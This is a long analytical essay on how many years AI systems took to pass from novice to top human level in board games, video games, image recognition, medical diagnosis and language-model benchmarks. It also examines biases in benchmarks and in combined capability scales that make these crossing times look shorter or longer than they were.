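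AlphaGo's rise covered only a small part of the human range, though it felt sudden. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, and nineteen months later it beat Ke Jie, a professional 9 dan. Go ranks span 45 steps from 30 kyu to professional 9 dan, and AlphaGo rose seven of them between those two matches. Those seven were among the smallest, because professional ranks are closer together in strength than amateur ones.

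Handicap stones allow a rough estimate of how fast AlphaGo closed the gap that earlier programs had left. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a head start of four stones. The amateur ladder from 30 kyu to 7 dan has 36 steps of about one stone each, and the best professionals are perhaps two or three stones stronger than its top, so four stones are about a tenth of the range. Programs had taken at least 25 years to cover the other nine tenths. If they then stood still until 2015 and AlphaGo made up all four stones in two years, it gained two stones a year, compared with an average of at most 1.3 over the whole crossing. Ishida was in his sixties, so the real gap to the best player was probably larger and AlphaGo's pace somewhat faster.

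It was also partly foreseen. In January 2015, nine months before the match with Fan Hui, Grace looked at a graph of Go programs' past ranks and wrote that the programs were not yet superhuman "but getting close".

### Draughts, poker, backgammon and StarCraft

For draughts, or checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years, from 1956 to 1994. In 1956 Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on American television. Nobody recorded how well it played. AI Impacts' main evidence is that IBM's president expected a demonstration to shareholders to raise the company's stock price by fifteen points, which weakly suggests that the program was no worse than a beginner. In 1962 the program beat a man whom IBM's newsletter described as a former Connecticut champion, although he didn't win that title until 1966.

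The end date is also uncertain. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook took the title. The six draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley. By 2007 there was no doubt, because Schaeffer's team had worked out how to play draughts without ever losing. Counting to 2007 gives 51 years. AI Impacts found several contradictions in its main source, Wikipedia, and calls its own data somewhat unreliable.

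*AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives a crossing time of 18 years for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It counts from 1997, when a program called Loki played better than the average person, to 2015, when Cepheus became practically unbeatable. Both dates are debatable. An earlier program, Orac, reportedly beat professional-level players in private tests in 1983 but mostly lost to champions the next year, so programs may have been past the beginner stage long before Loki. Being unbeatable is also a higher standard than being better than the best person. Polaris, a program from 2007, narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six. Depending on which programs mark the start and end, the crossing took between 10 and 32 years. Poker without fixed bets took a little longer. Claudico finished slightly behind four professionals in 2015, Libratus beat four by a wide margin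 in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at a table of six in 2019.

Grace gives about two decades for backgammon but doesn't specify when that period starts or ends. The dice make it especially hard to date when programs reached the top of the human range. In 1979 one of Berliner's programs beat the reigning world champion in a short match, but Berliner concluded from his own analysis that the program had won because of better dice rolls, even though the champion played better.

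*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a figure of about 21 years for the video game StarCraft, though its dates, 1998 to 2018, are 20 years apart. The starting date is the year the game came out. It relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, which gave Korzekwa the impression that a simple program could always beat someone who had just learned the game. The period ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar winning 5–0 against the professional player MaNa, who had apparently finished 13th in the 2018 championship circuit.

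But AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010, so the count starts with one game and ends with another. A count for StarCraft II alone could not exceed eight years. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind announced the project only in November 2016 and released the tools for connecting programs to the game in August 2017. AI probably passed through the upper part of the range very quickly once a well-funded team tried.

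AlphaStar had still not passed the best human player by the last result on record. Fortune's *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game StarCraft 2* (2019) reports that it could defeat 99.8% of human players. Korzekwa adds that the comparison depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

| Game | Entry | Exit | Years | Quality of evidence |
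|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, rating about 800 | 2006, rating above any human's | 49 (40 to Deep Blue's win) | Good at the top; unsourced at the bottom, but entry came before 1967 |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, beat the top-ranked player | More than 30 | Good at the top; guesses at the bottom |
| English draughts | About 1956, beginner | 1994, drew with the champion | About 38 | Weak at both ends |
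| Limit hold'em poker | 1997, better than average | 2015, practically unbeatable | 18 | Good records, but neither end matches the human range |
| Backgammon | Not given | Not given | About 20 | Weak |
| StarCraft | 1998, beat new players | 2018, high professional level | 20 | Impression at the bottom; best player not passed; two versions of the game |

The two best-documented crossings, chess and Go, both took more than thirty years, and the short figures all cover only part of the range. The six rows are not independent measurements, because chess, Go and draughts programs improved during the same decades and on the same ever-faster computers. Research effort was also much greater at some times than at others. Grace points out that the programs for chess, Go, backgammon and poker used different algorithms, but she thinks the games are alike enough that they could all be exceptions to a more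 general pattern.

### AlphaZero's four hours

In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its first moves were random. DeepMind reported that after about four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best engines of the time. AI Impacts estimates its rating at just under 3500, based on a small and unclearly labelled graph. So one program went from below beginner level to far above Carlsen in a few hours, which might suggest that the crossing time for chess is also that short.

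Crossing time tracks the best system in existence at each date, so the four hours AlphaZero took to go from beginner to superhuman at chess in 2017 are not a crossing time. They measure how fast one program learned, not how fast the field improved. The best chess programs had already been superhuman for eleven years by then, and the half-trained AlphaZero that played like a beginner was far weaker than they were. Its training also followed decades of work on finding methods that work and building computers that can run them.

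Four hours was also enough partly because DeepMind generated the practice games on about 5,000 specialised chips. A single chip would have needed about 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to do the same work.

If nobody had built a chess program before AlphaZero, the best chess AI would have gone from random play to superhuman play within hours. The actual crossing was slow because people built hundreds of weaker programs along the way and entered them in competitions. AI could still jump over most of the human range in a field where every early system fails completely, or where a developer keeps its intermediate versions private, even if the underlying research takes decades.

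### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models are now passing through the human range in chess, decades after specialised programs did. They started below that range. In early tests by Saplin, in *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, the models played 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random, and none won a game, even though their instructions listed the legal moves.

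GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, was an exception. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2*, a public list that covers models released up to November 2026, gives it a rating of 1643. That agrees fairly well with an estimate of about 1750 that *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites for GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably the same version. GPT-4 had come out six months earlier and is much better at almost everything else, but its rating on the list is 6, compared with 400 for a program that picks legal moves at random.

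General-purpose models therefore entered the human range in 2023, but most later models scored below it. In 2025, o3, rated about 758, was the only model Kolasani and colleagues tested that scored above the average rating of 611 among Chess.com's 63 million players. On the Lichess-scale list, no model beat the 2023 record for more than two years, after which the record rose quickly.

| Released | Model | Lichess rating | Estimated FIDE rating |
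|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | none given |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1963 | 1735 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 2040 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2132 |

The latest record comes from only 13 games, and its 95% range runs from 2038 to 2449, so it isn't clear that Gemini 4 Carbon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has played 61 games and has a rating of 1996. Lists also differ in how they rate the same model. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to the list's 2178, but Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports another leaderboard that had it in first place in April with only 1869. Lists agree more about which company leads. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini models were also first in every game of Kaggle's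 Game Arena, a platform that tests AI models on chess, poker and the party game Werewolf.

Much of the improvement comes from keeping better track of the board. GPT-4 chose a legal move on its first attempt 86.9% of the time. At that rate, its chance of playing a 40-move game without trying an illegal move is $0.869^{40}$, or about 0.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 99.8%, which gives it a 92% chance. Chess engines never had this problem because their programmers wrote the rules into them.

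Specialised programs reached an estimated FIDE rating of about 2132 between the late 1970s and early 1980s, more than twenty years after Bernstein's program. General-purpose models got there about three years after GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They have so far progressed roughly seven times as fast as the specialised programs, but they started with far better computers and learned from text that included huge numbers of recorded chess games. Their progress was also much less steady, with no visible gain for two years and then a gain of several hundred points within months.

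The type of model doesn't seem to limit ratings. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a language model, trained on chess games written out as text, that reached an estimated 2630, stronger than most grandmasters. As a specialist, it doesn't count towards the second passage, but it suggests that a developer who cared enough about chess could make a general-purpose model much stronger. The hybrid program by Bhaskar and colleagues, which reached 2697, is weaker evidence. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that the program's chess network rates 2987 alone, while the language model without it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

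The best estimated FIDE rating for a general-purpose model is still about 750 points below Carlsen's peak. It rose by about 400 points in the year to November 2026, and at that pace it would pass his peak in two years. At the pace since February 2026, it would take six years.

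## Fixed tests with a human reference score

For skills without a rating system, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks with human baselines. If people at two different levels have taken the same test, the crossing time for that part of the human range is the number of years between AI passing the lower score and passing the higher one. This is less than four years on most of the well-known tests, compared with decades for chess and Go. But some of the human scores come from a single person, and one isn't based on anyone's test results.

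### Photographs

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had five guesses at each. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in the first year to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, counting from the 1998 image-recognition network LeNet to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They took only three more years to pass a trained person. ImageNet dates from 2009, so the 14 years are a rough figure for image recognition in general.

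The untrained level comes from five people, all AI Impacts staff or their friends. They had no time limit and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The best program of 2011 got 74.2% right, just enough to beat the least accurate of them, while no program beat the most accurate until 2014. The three-year crossing could therefore have been anything from one year to four, depending on which of the five set the untrained level.

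The trained level comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images, then labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1% of them wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%, apparently the first to beat the human figure. But with only 1,500 images, the human figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points could easily be due to chance. The winner of that year's contest had an error rate of 3.57%, which is a clear lead.

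Still, someone who has practised on 500 images is unlikely to be the best in the world. About 24% of the annotator's mistakes came from not realising that a category existed, and another 37% from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog. Without those mistakes, the error rate would have been about 2.0%, lower than that of any contest winner.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this with five trained people. They also changed the marking, because many photographs show several things and the official answer names only one. They found that only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On that evidence, the crossing took eight years rather than three. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, marked the same images again two years later. Two large models scored 97.8% and 98.6%,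 against 97.4% for the best person. That person was still slightly ahead on objects but well behind on animals and plants. About 40% of the mistakes made by the model that scored 97.8% were ones that a person who knew the categories would find obviously wrong.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. Doctors diagnose it from photographs, and their accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they flag, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) took the average of 14 ophthalmologists as the expert level and compared published programs with it.

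| Year | Who | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% | 0.77 |
| 1996 | First program | 88.4% | 83.5% | 0.72 |
| 2007 | Later program | 86% | 77% | 0.63 |
| 2013 | Later program | 97% | 59% | 0.56 |
| 2016 | Later program | 94% | 72% | 0.66 |
| Late 2016 | Google's program | 97.5% | 93.4% | 0.91 |

The last column combines the two measures so that guessing scores 0 and perfect diagnosis scores 1. The programs worked on different sets of photographs, so they may not have got worse after 1996, but the scores show no steady progress toward the expert level.

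Johnson concludes that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates given, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. There is no novice score, so those twenty years cover only a small part of the human range, near the top. This is the main counterexample to the idea that AI passes through the human range quickly whenever a test has a clear score.

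Even the end date depends on which doctors and patients are in the test. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports a study in which a program was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but about as accurate as retina specialists. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. A program that matches experts on one set of photographs can evidently do worse than they do on another.

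### MMLU

Language models made it possible to test one system on many subjects at once. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower human score of 34.5%, from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The paper doesn't report next to that figure how many workers took part or which questions they saw.

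Each question has four options, so a quarter of the marks are free. If someone knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}$$

A score of 34.5% then corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers. That is close to novice level, as expected of people answering professional questions in law and medicine without having studied either.

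The upper score, 89.8%, is an estimate. For subjects whose questions came from a real exam with published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the American medical licensing exams. For the rest, they made an educated guess. The estimate represents a panel of strong candidates, each answering only questions on their own subject. A single person probably couldn't match it, but the best specialist in each subject could beat it.

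AI passed the lower score in 2020. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26.0%, barely better than guessing, but the full 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. A smaller model with extra training on answering questions scored 48.9%. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported 67.6% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. Expert forecasters had predicted 63.4% for June 2023, 15 months later.

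Google's Gemini Ultra passed the upper score in December 2023 with 90.0%, by generating 32 reasoned answers to each question and taking the majority answer when enough of them agreed. It scored 83.7% with the more usual method, so a stricter rule would put the date later. By Google's figure, the crossing took about three and a half years. Scores rose by roughly one percentage point a month both before and after Chinchilla.

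### MATH

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems from the test set without a calculator. A computer science doctoral student who disliked mathematics solved 8. The others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The doctoral student's 40% and the medalist's 90% became the standard human scores.

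Neither score is precise. With only 20 problems, a score of 8 is compatible with a true level from 19% to 64%, and a score of 18 with one from 68% to 99%. A doctoral student in computer science is also far from a novice. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects human baselines for a combined scale of many tests, mislabels both scores as "MATH level 5", the hardest of the five grades of problem, although the students' problems came from all five. Comparing a model's level 5 score with the students' scores therefore holds the model to a harder test than the students took, which makes it appear to pass them later than it did.

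In March 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if scores kept rising with model size as they had so far, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%. They rightly called this impractical and expected that progress would need new methods. Fifteen months later Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters and extensive training on scientific text, scored 50.3% by taking the most common of many answers to each problem. The lower human score is imprecise, but this hardly matters here because the record went straight from 6.9% to 50.3%, so almost any choice of lower level gives the same date.

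*openai GPT o1* (2024), a blog post summarising OpenAI's results, reports that o1 had reached 94.8% by September 2024, compared with 60.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. AI took at most two and a quarter years to go from the doctoral student's level to the gold medallist's.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% of the full set of 448 questions right, spending over half an hour on each on average with full access to the web. Experts in the relevant field got 65%. AI developers mostly report scores on Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, roughly those that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.

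Non-experts scored 21.9% on Diamond. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it can't serve as the lower end of a range. The score is so low because questions were selected for Diamond based on whether these same non-experts got them wrong.

The same selection inflates the experts' score. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert scores on Diamond: 81.2% for the experts whose answers helped choose the questions, and 69.7% for experts whom OpenAI recruited afterwards. The lower score is the fairer measure because the questions were not chosen based on what those experts knew.

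For the lower end, the full test's 34% is more meaningful. When GPQA came out in late 2023, the best model was GPT-4, which scored 39% and had been available since March. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 had passed the level of people with doctorates. A press report quoted by Human Progress gives o1's score on Diamond as 78%. o3 passed the higher expert score in December, when OpenAI announced it with 87.7%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). A later OpenAI chart puts o3 at 83.3%, still above the experts' 81.2%.

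AI therefore took 18 months to reach the fairer expert score and 21 months to reach the higher one. Both counts start from the score of people who had, or nearly had, a doctorate in another science and could search the web for half an hour, so they leave out most of the range between a novice and an expert.

| Test | Lower human score | Upper human score | Best AI passed them in | Years between |
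|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81%, median of five untrained people | 94.9%, one trained person | 2012 and 2015 | 3 |
| ImageNet, marked again | As above | Best of five trained people | 2012 and 2020 | 8 |
| MMLU | 34.5%, crowd workers | 89.8%, estimated | 2020 and December 2023 | About 3.5 |
| MATH | 40%, one doctoral student | 90%, one olympiad gold medallist | June 2022 and, at the latest, September 2024 | At most 2.25 |
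| GPQA | 34%, skilled non-experts (full set) | 69.7%, experts (Diamond) | March 2023 and September 2024 | 1.5 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None | Average ophthalmologist | Just below it in 1996, level in late 2016 | 20, upper end only |

Margondai and colleagues review results of this kind and conclude that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years. That fits GPQA and roughly fits MATH. It doesn't fit ImageNet with the stricter human baseline, or retinopathy, which took twenty years. Tests that take AI decades are also less likely to become famous as examples of rapid progress.

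### Puzzles that people find easy

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, which removes the main advantage of a system trained on most of the internet.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how people do on ARC. In it, 946 people from Mechanical Turk were given the harder evaluation puzzles, and most tried five each. On average they solved 64.2% within three attempts and 60.2% within two. A separate group averaged 76.2% within three attempts on the easier training puzzles, so anyone comparing scores needs to specify the set. A quarter of the people on the evaluation set dropped out early, and the three-attempt average lies between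 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how they would have done on the puzzles they skipped.

After five years, the best AI result on the public list was 42.0% in two attempts. It came from a language model that wrote about 8,000 candidate programs and chose among their answers by vote. Models now solve almost the whole test.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. The average test-taker solves about 60% of its tasks. The best AI solved 3.0% in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026. Margondai and colleagues describe the best verified commercial systems as still far below people at the end of 2025, which would mean that AI passed the average test-taker in the last few weeks of those nine months.

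But 84.6% isn't necessarily better than the best person. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. Essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person, but not necessarily the same person each time. Results from the first ARC suggest that individuals differ widely. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on every puzzle, about 11% of people would solve all five of theirs and fewer than 1% would solve none. In fact, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. People who left after one or two puzzles account for part of this, and some puzzles are harder than others, but many people would probably solve nearly all of ARC. In those nine months, AI went from almost complete failure to somewhere in the upper half of the human range.

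A long wait followed by a short crossing does not require a sudden breakthrough. Suppose that every puzzle on a test has the same difficulty, and that the chance of solving one follows the Elo formula, with the puzzle as the opponent. An AI system starts 1,000 points below the puzzles and gains 200 points a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% |

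When a test's questions are all about equally hard, the score shows little progress until the system gets close to that difficulty. Here the underlying ability improves at the same rate throughout, but the score barely moves for the first two years and then rises from 9% to 91% in four years. Someone who saw only the first two years of scores might conclude that the method doesn't work.

This can't fully explain ARC-AGI-2. In the same invented units, going from 3.0% to 84.6% is a gain of 900 points in nine months, which would be extraordinarily fast. Progress on these puzzles probably did speed up as developers focused on them and models learned to reason at length. Still, the calculation shows that years of scores near zero are weak evidence that the eventual crossing will be slow. A forecaster who assumed otherwise would have been misled by both ImageNet's 14 years and the first ARC's five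 years.

### Tests lie just beyond current systems

People who write tests want them to be useful, so they choose questions that current AI gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote MMLU, for example, because models had beaten the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and had matched the human score on its harder replacement about a year after that. By the time a new test appears, AI is often close to the human range on the skill or already inside it. The scores don't cover the years AI took to reach that point, so the crossing time looks too short.

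Records from games have the opposite bias, because they over-represent skills in which AI crosses the human range slowly. The crossing time for an average skill may well lie between the estimates from the two kinds of evidence.

A test can also exaggerate how fast models improve if its authors choose questions that particular models failed. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 ImageNet photographs on which the best models of 2022 made glaring mistakes. One of those models, which was about as good as the best person on ImageNet as a whole, scored zero because the selection had started from its mistakes. Most of the older models they tried, some dating back to 2012, got between 10 and 25 right. A new model that hadn't been used in the selection got 42. A good part of the rise from zero to 62% on a chart that begins with the model that scored zero therefore comes from how the photographs were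 chosen.

### Questions leak into training data

Language models learn from text on the web, where test questions often end up and some originate. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and many of the problems in MATH are on a public forum for competition mathematics.

SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, provides a clear case of memorisation. In research cited by Margondai and colleagues, models had to name the faulty file from only a description of the bug. They succeeded far more often for projects in the test than for other projects, which suggests that they remembered the code. By one estimate, leaked solutions and weak checks together inflated success rates severalfold.

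Leakage of test material into training data makes the crossing time look too short. A model older than the test can't have seen the finished version, but later models can learn from years of discussion and copied answers. Models therefore reach the upper human score earlier than they would without leakage, while the date they reach the lower score is affected less.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 ImageNet test photographs, or 1.6%, among the training images. When they removed the copies and retrained two models, the stronger model's score fell from 97.8% to 97.4% and the weaker one's from 84.8% to 84.6%. These drops are small next to the errors in SWE-bench, but 0.4 points was also the stronger model's entire lead over the best person. Every copy had a different label in training than in the test. The copies could still help because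 many photographs show more than one thing, and about two thirds of the training labels were also correct.

### Faulty questions cap the score

Some test questions have the wrong answer in the answer key, so a model that answers them correctly loses marks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation images are mislabeled, and Margondai and colleagues cite a figure of 6.5% for errors in MMLU.

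On MMLU this makes the crossing look longer. The estimate of 89.8% for experts comes largely from results on real exams, so faults in MMLU's own marking don't lower it, but they do lower every model's score. If a model gets none of the faulty questions right, it needs about 96% on the sound ones to reach 89.8% overall:

$$\frac{0.898}{1 - 0.065} \approx 0.96$$

The difference between 90% and 96% could be a year's work near the top of a test.

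Faulty questions on ImageNet lowered one model's score more than the best person's, even though both answered the same questions. Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 of the model's apparent mistakes and found that 44% were not clearly mistakes. After the correction, the model's score rose from 96.3% to 97.9%, while the best person's rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%. An earlier panel had checked that person's answers, but nobody had checked many of the model's, some of which were correct labels that no one had thought of. Before the correction the model appeared to be a point behind the best person, so the faults made AI appear to pass people later than it did.

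### A percentage has a ceiling

Two of the six students who took the MATH problems scored 18 out of 20. One, the gold medallist, lost both marks through small arithmetic errors. The other had qualified several times for the American national olympiad. For people this good, the test mostly measures how carefully they calculate by hand within an hour. It can't show how much better one of them is at mathematics than the other, or how far either is from the best living mathematician.

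This bias probably shortens recorded crossing times the most. A model is recorded as passing the best human when it scores near 100%, even if the hardest question is too easy to measure most of the upper part of the human range. The only remedy is a harder test with its own human scores, and such tests are rare because people who can do well on them are few and expensive.

*Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, gave 79 of its problems to five teams whose members ranged from olympiad medallists to researchers with doctorates. The strongest team consisted of mathematics students with olympiad experience rather than researchers. Together the teams solved 50.6% of the problems, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model tested that scored higher.

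If we count from Minerva in 2022 to the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the crossing in mathematics took nearly three and a half years, rather than the two and a quarter years that MATH alone gives. The two tests don't form a single scale, and the teams had a time limit while the models had a limit on how much text they could produce. The teams' combined coverage is a harder standard than any one team's score, but the teams did not include the world's leading mathematicians, so even the longer count may stop short of the top of the human range.

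## Scales marked with levels of human expertise

Most tests cover only a short stretch of the human range. To follow AI from an ordinary person's level to the top of a profession, researchers have to join several tests into one scale. A team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method gives each model one number, its capability, and each test two. A test's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

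$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability, $D_b$ the difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the slope. This is the Elo formula in other units, with the test as the opponent and a slope added.

The team had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and looked for the values that best reproduce them. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The team therefore gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and set the other values relative to it.

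On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The formula then predicts these scores on WinoGrande and on an invented harder test:

| Model | WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Invented test (difficulty 2.5, slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1.60) | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5 (2.65) | 93% | 57% |

The formula also works backwards. A test-taker who scores a fraction $s$ has a capability of

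$$C = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

so a group of people who got 40% on the invented test would have a capability of 2.3. The formula would then predict 91% for them on WinoGrande, even if none of them had ever seen it. That is how the method compares test-takers who sat different tests. It works only if whoever does better on one test also does better on the others.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is now fitted to 59 tests and 264 models. The index had no human baseline at launch, according to a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

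### Groups of people as test-takers

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human levels to the Rosetta Stone scale by entering groups of people as if they were models. Its "average humans" are mostly crowd workers. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in another field, and domain experts are specialists with doctorates or similar experience. A committee of experts is a group with a pooled score, and top performers are people with exceptional results, such as olympiad medallists. The lab then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the top three models at each date and noted where it crossed each human level.

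| Group | Capability | Date on the line | Distance from an earlier level | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | – | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 0.99 above average human | 14 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 1.00 above skilled generalist | 15 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | None given | 0.43 above domain expert | – |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) | 1.99 above domain expert | 29 |

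The distance from average human to top performer is 3.98 units, which the line covers in 58 months. The domain expert is halfway between them, so going from expert to top performer would take as long as going from average human to expert. At this pace of about 0.82 units a year, the line would have reached the committee of experts around November 2025.

All four dates come from one straight line, so any two levels a unit apart will be about 15 months apart, and the even spacing is not evidence that progress was steady. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that distances on the ECI depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain as going from 115 to 130. This dependence hardly affects the past dates, since models at those levels already exist. It matters for the forecast, which assumes progress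 will stay linear on this particular scale for more than two years after the last crossing.

Progress may not have followed a straight line so far. In the original Rosetta Stone data, the best models gained 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year after that. But the team's method for detecting accelerations also reported them in 38% of simulations that had none, so the acceleration is plausible but not certain.

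### How few scores each level has

The lab's list contains 14 human scores for the five groups. Skilled generalists have four. Domain experts have three, two of them on GPQA Diamond. Average humans also have three, counting a trivia test that the lab lists here but also says it removed. The committee and the top performers have two each.

Some of the 14 are weak, such as the skilled generalists' below-chance score on GPQA Diamond and the estimated expert score on MMLU. The committee's 79.6% on a test of professional finance tasks measures how often human experts agreed with one another, not how well they did the tasks.

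AI can also reach a level that combines several scores at a very different date from the individual scores. GPT-3 beat the crowd workers' MMLU score in 2020, more than two years before the line reached the average human. Models had beaten all three of the domain experts' scores before the line reached the domain-expert level in May 2025, if one accepts Google's own figure for Gemini Ultra on MMLU. Part of the delay arises because the line is fitted to the top three models, while crossing time depends only on the best one.

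The expert baselines in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also give earlier dates, at least in biology. The institute is a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models. People with doctorates scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions. The best models scored about 40% below that in 2022, passed it at the beginning of 2024 and were about 60% above it in 2025. They passed experts at solving problems with laboratory experiments in mid-2024, but on questions that included images they did not do so until mid-2025. Models therefore reached "expert level" within laboratory science on at least three different dates, spread over a year and a half, depending on the test.

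### The top-performer level

The forecast for October 2027 depends on where top performers fall on the scale, and the lab had only two scores for them. The olympiad gold medallist scored 90% on MATH, and a leading player scored 90% on GeoBench, which measures how often a player names the right country from images.

o1 had already beaten the medallist's score by September 2024, three years before the line is due to reach the top performers. In the original Rosetta Stone fit, o1 has a capability of only 2.28, about half the top performers' 4.53, though the two scales differ slightly. The fit can still put the medallist's group far above o1 because of how it counts errors. A group with a very high capability has an expected score of almost 100% on MATH, which misses the medallist's actual score by only ten points. Lowering the capability to match MATH better could produce a much larger miss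 on a harder test. The high position therefore probably comes mostly from GeoBench, and models were probably still below 90% there. But GeoBench is also one of the tests that the Rosetta Stone formula predicts badly. Google's Gemini models do better on it than their capabilities imply, and several of Anthropic's Claude models do worse.

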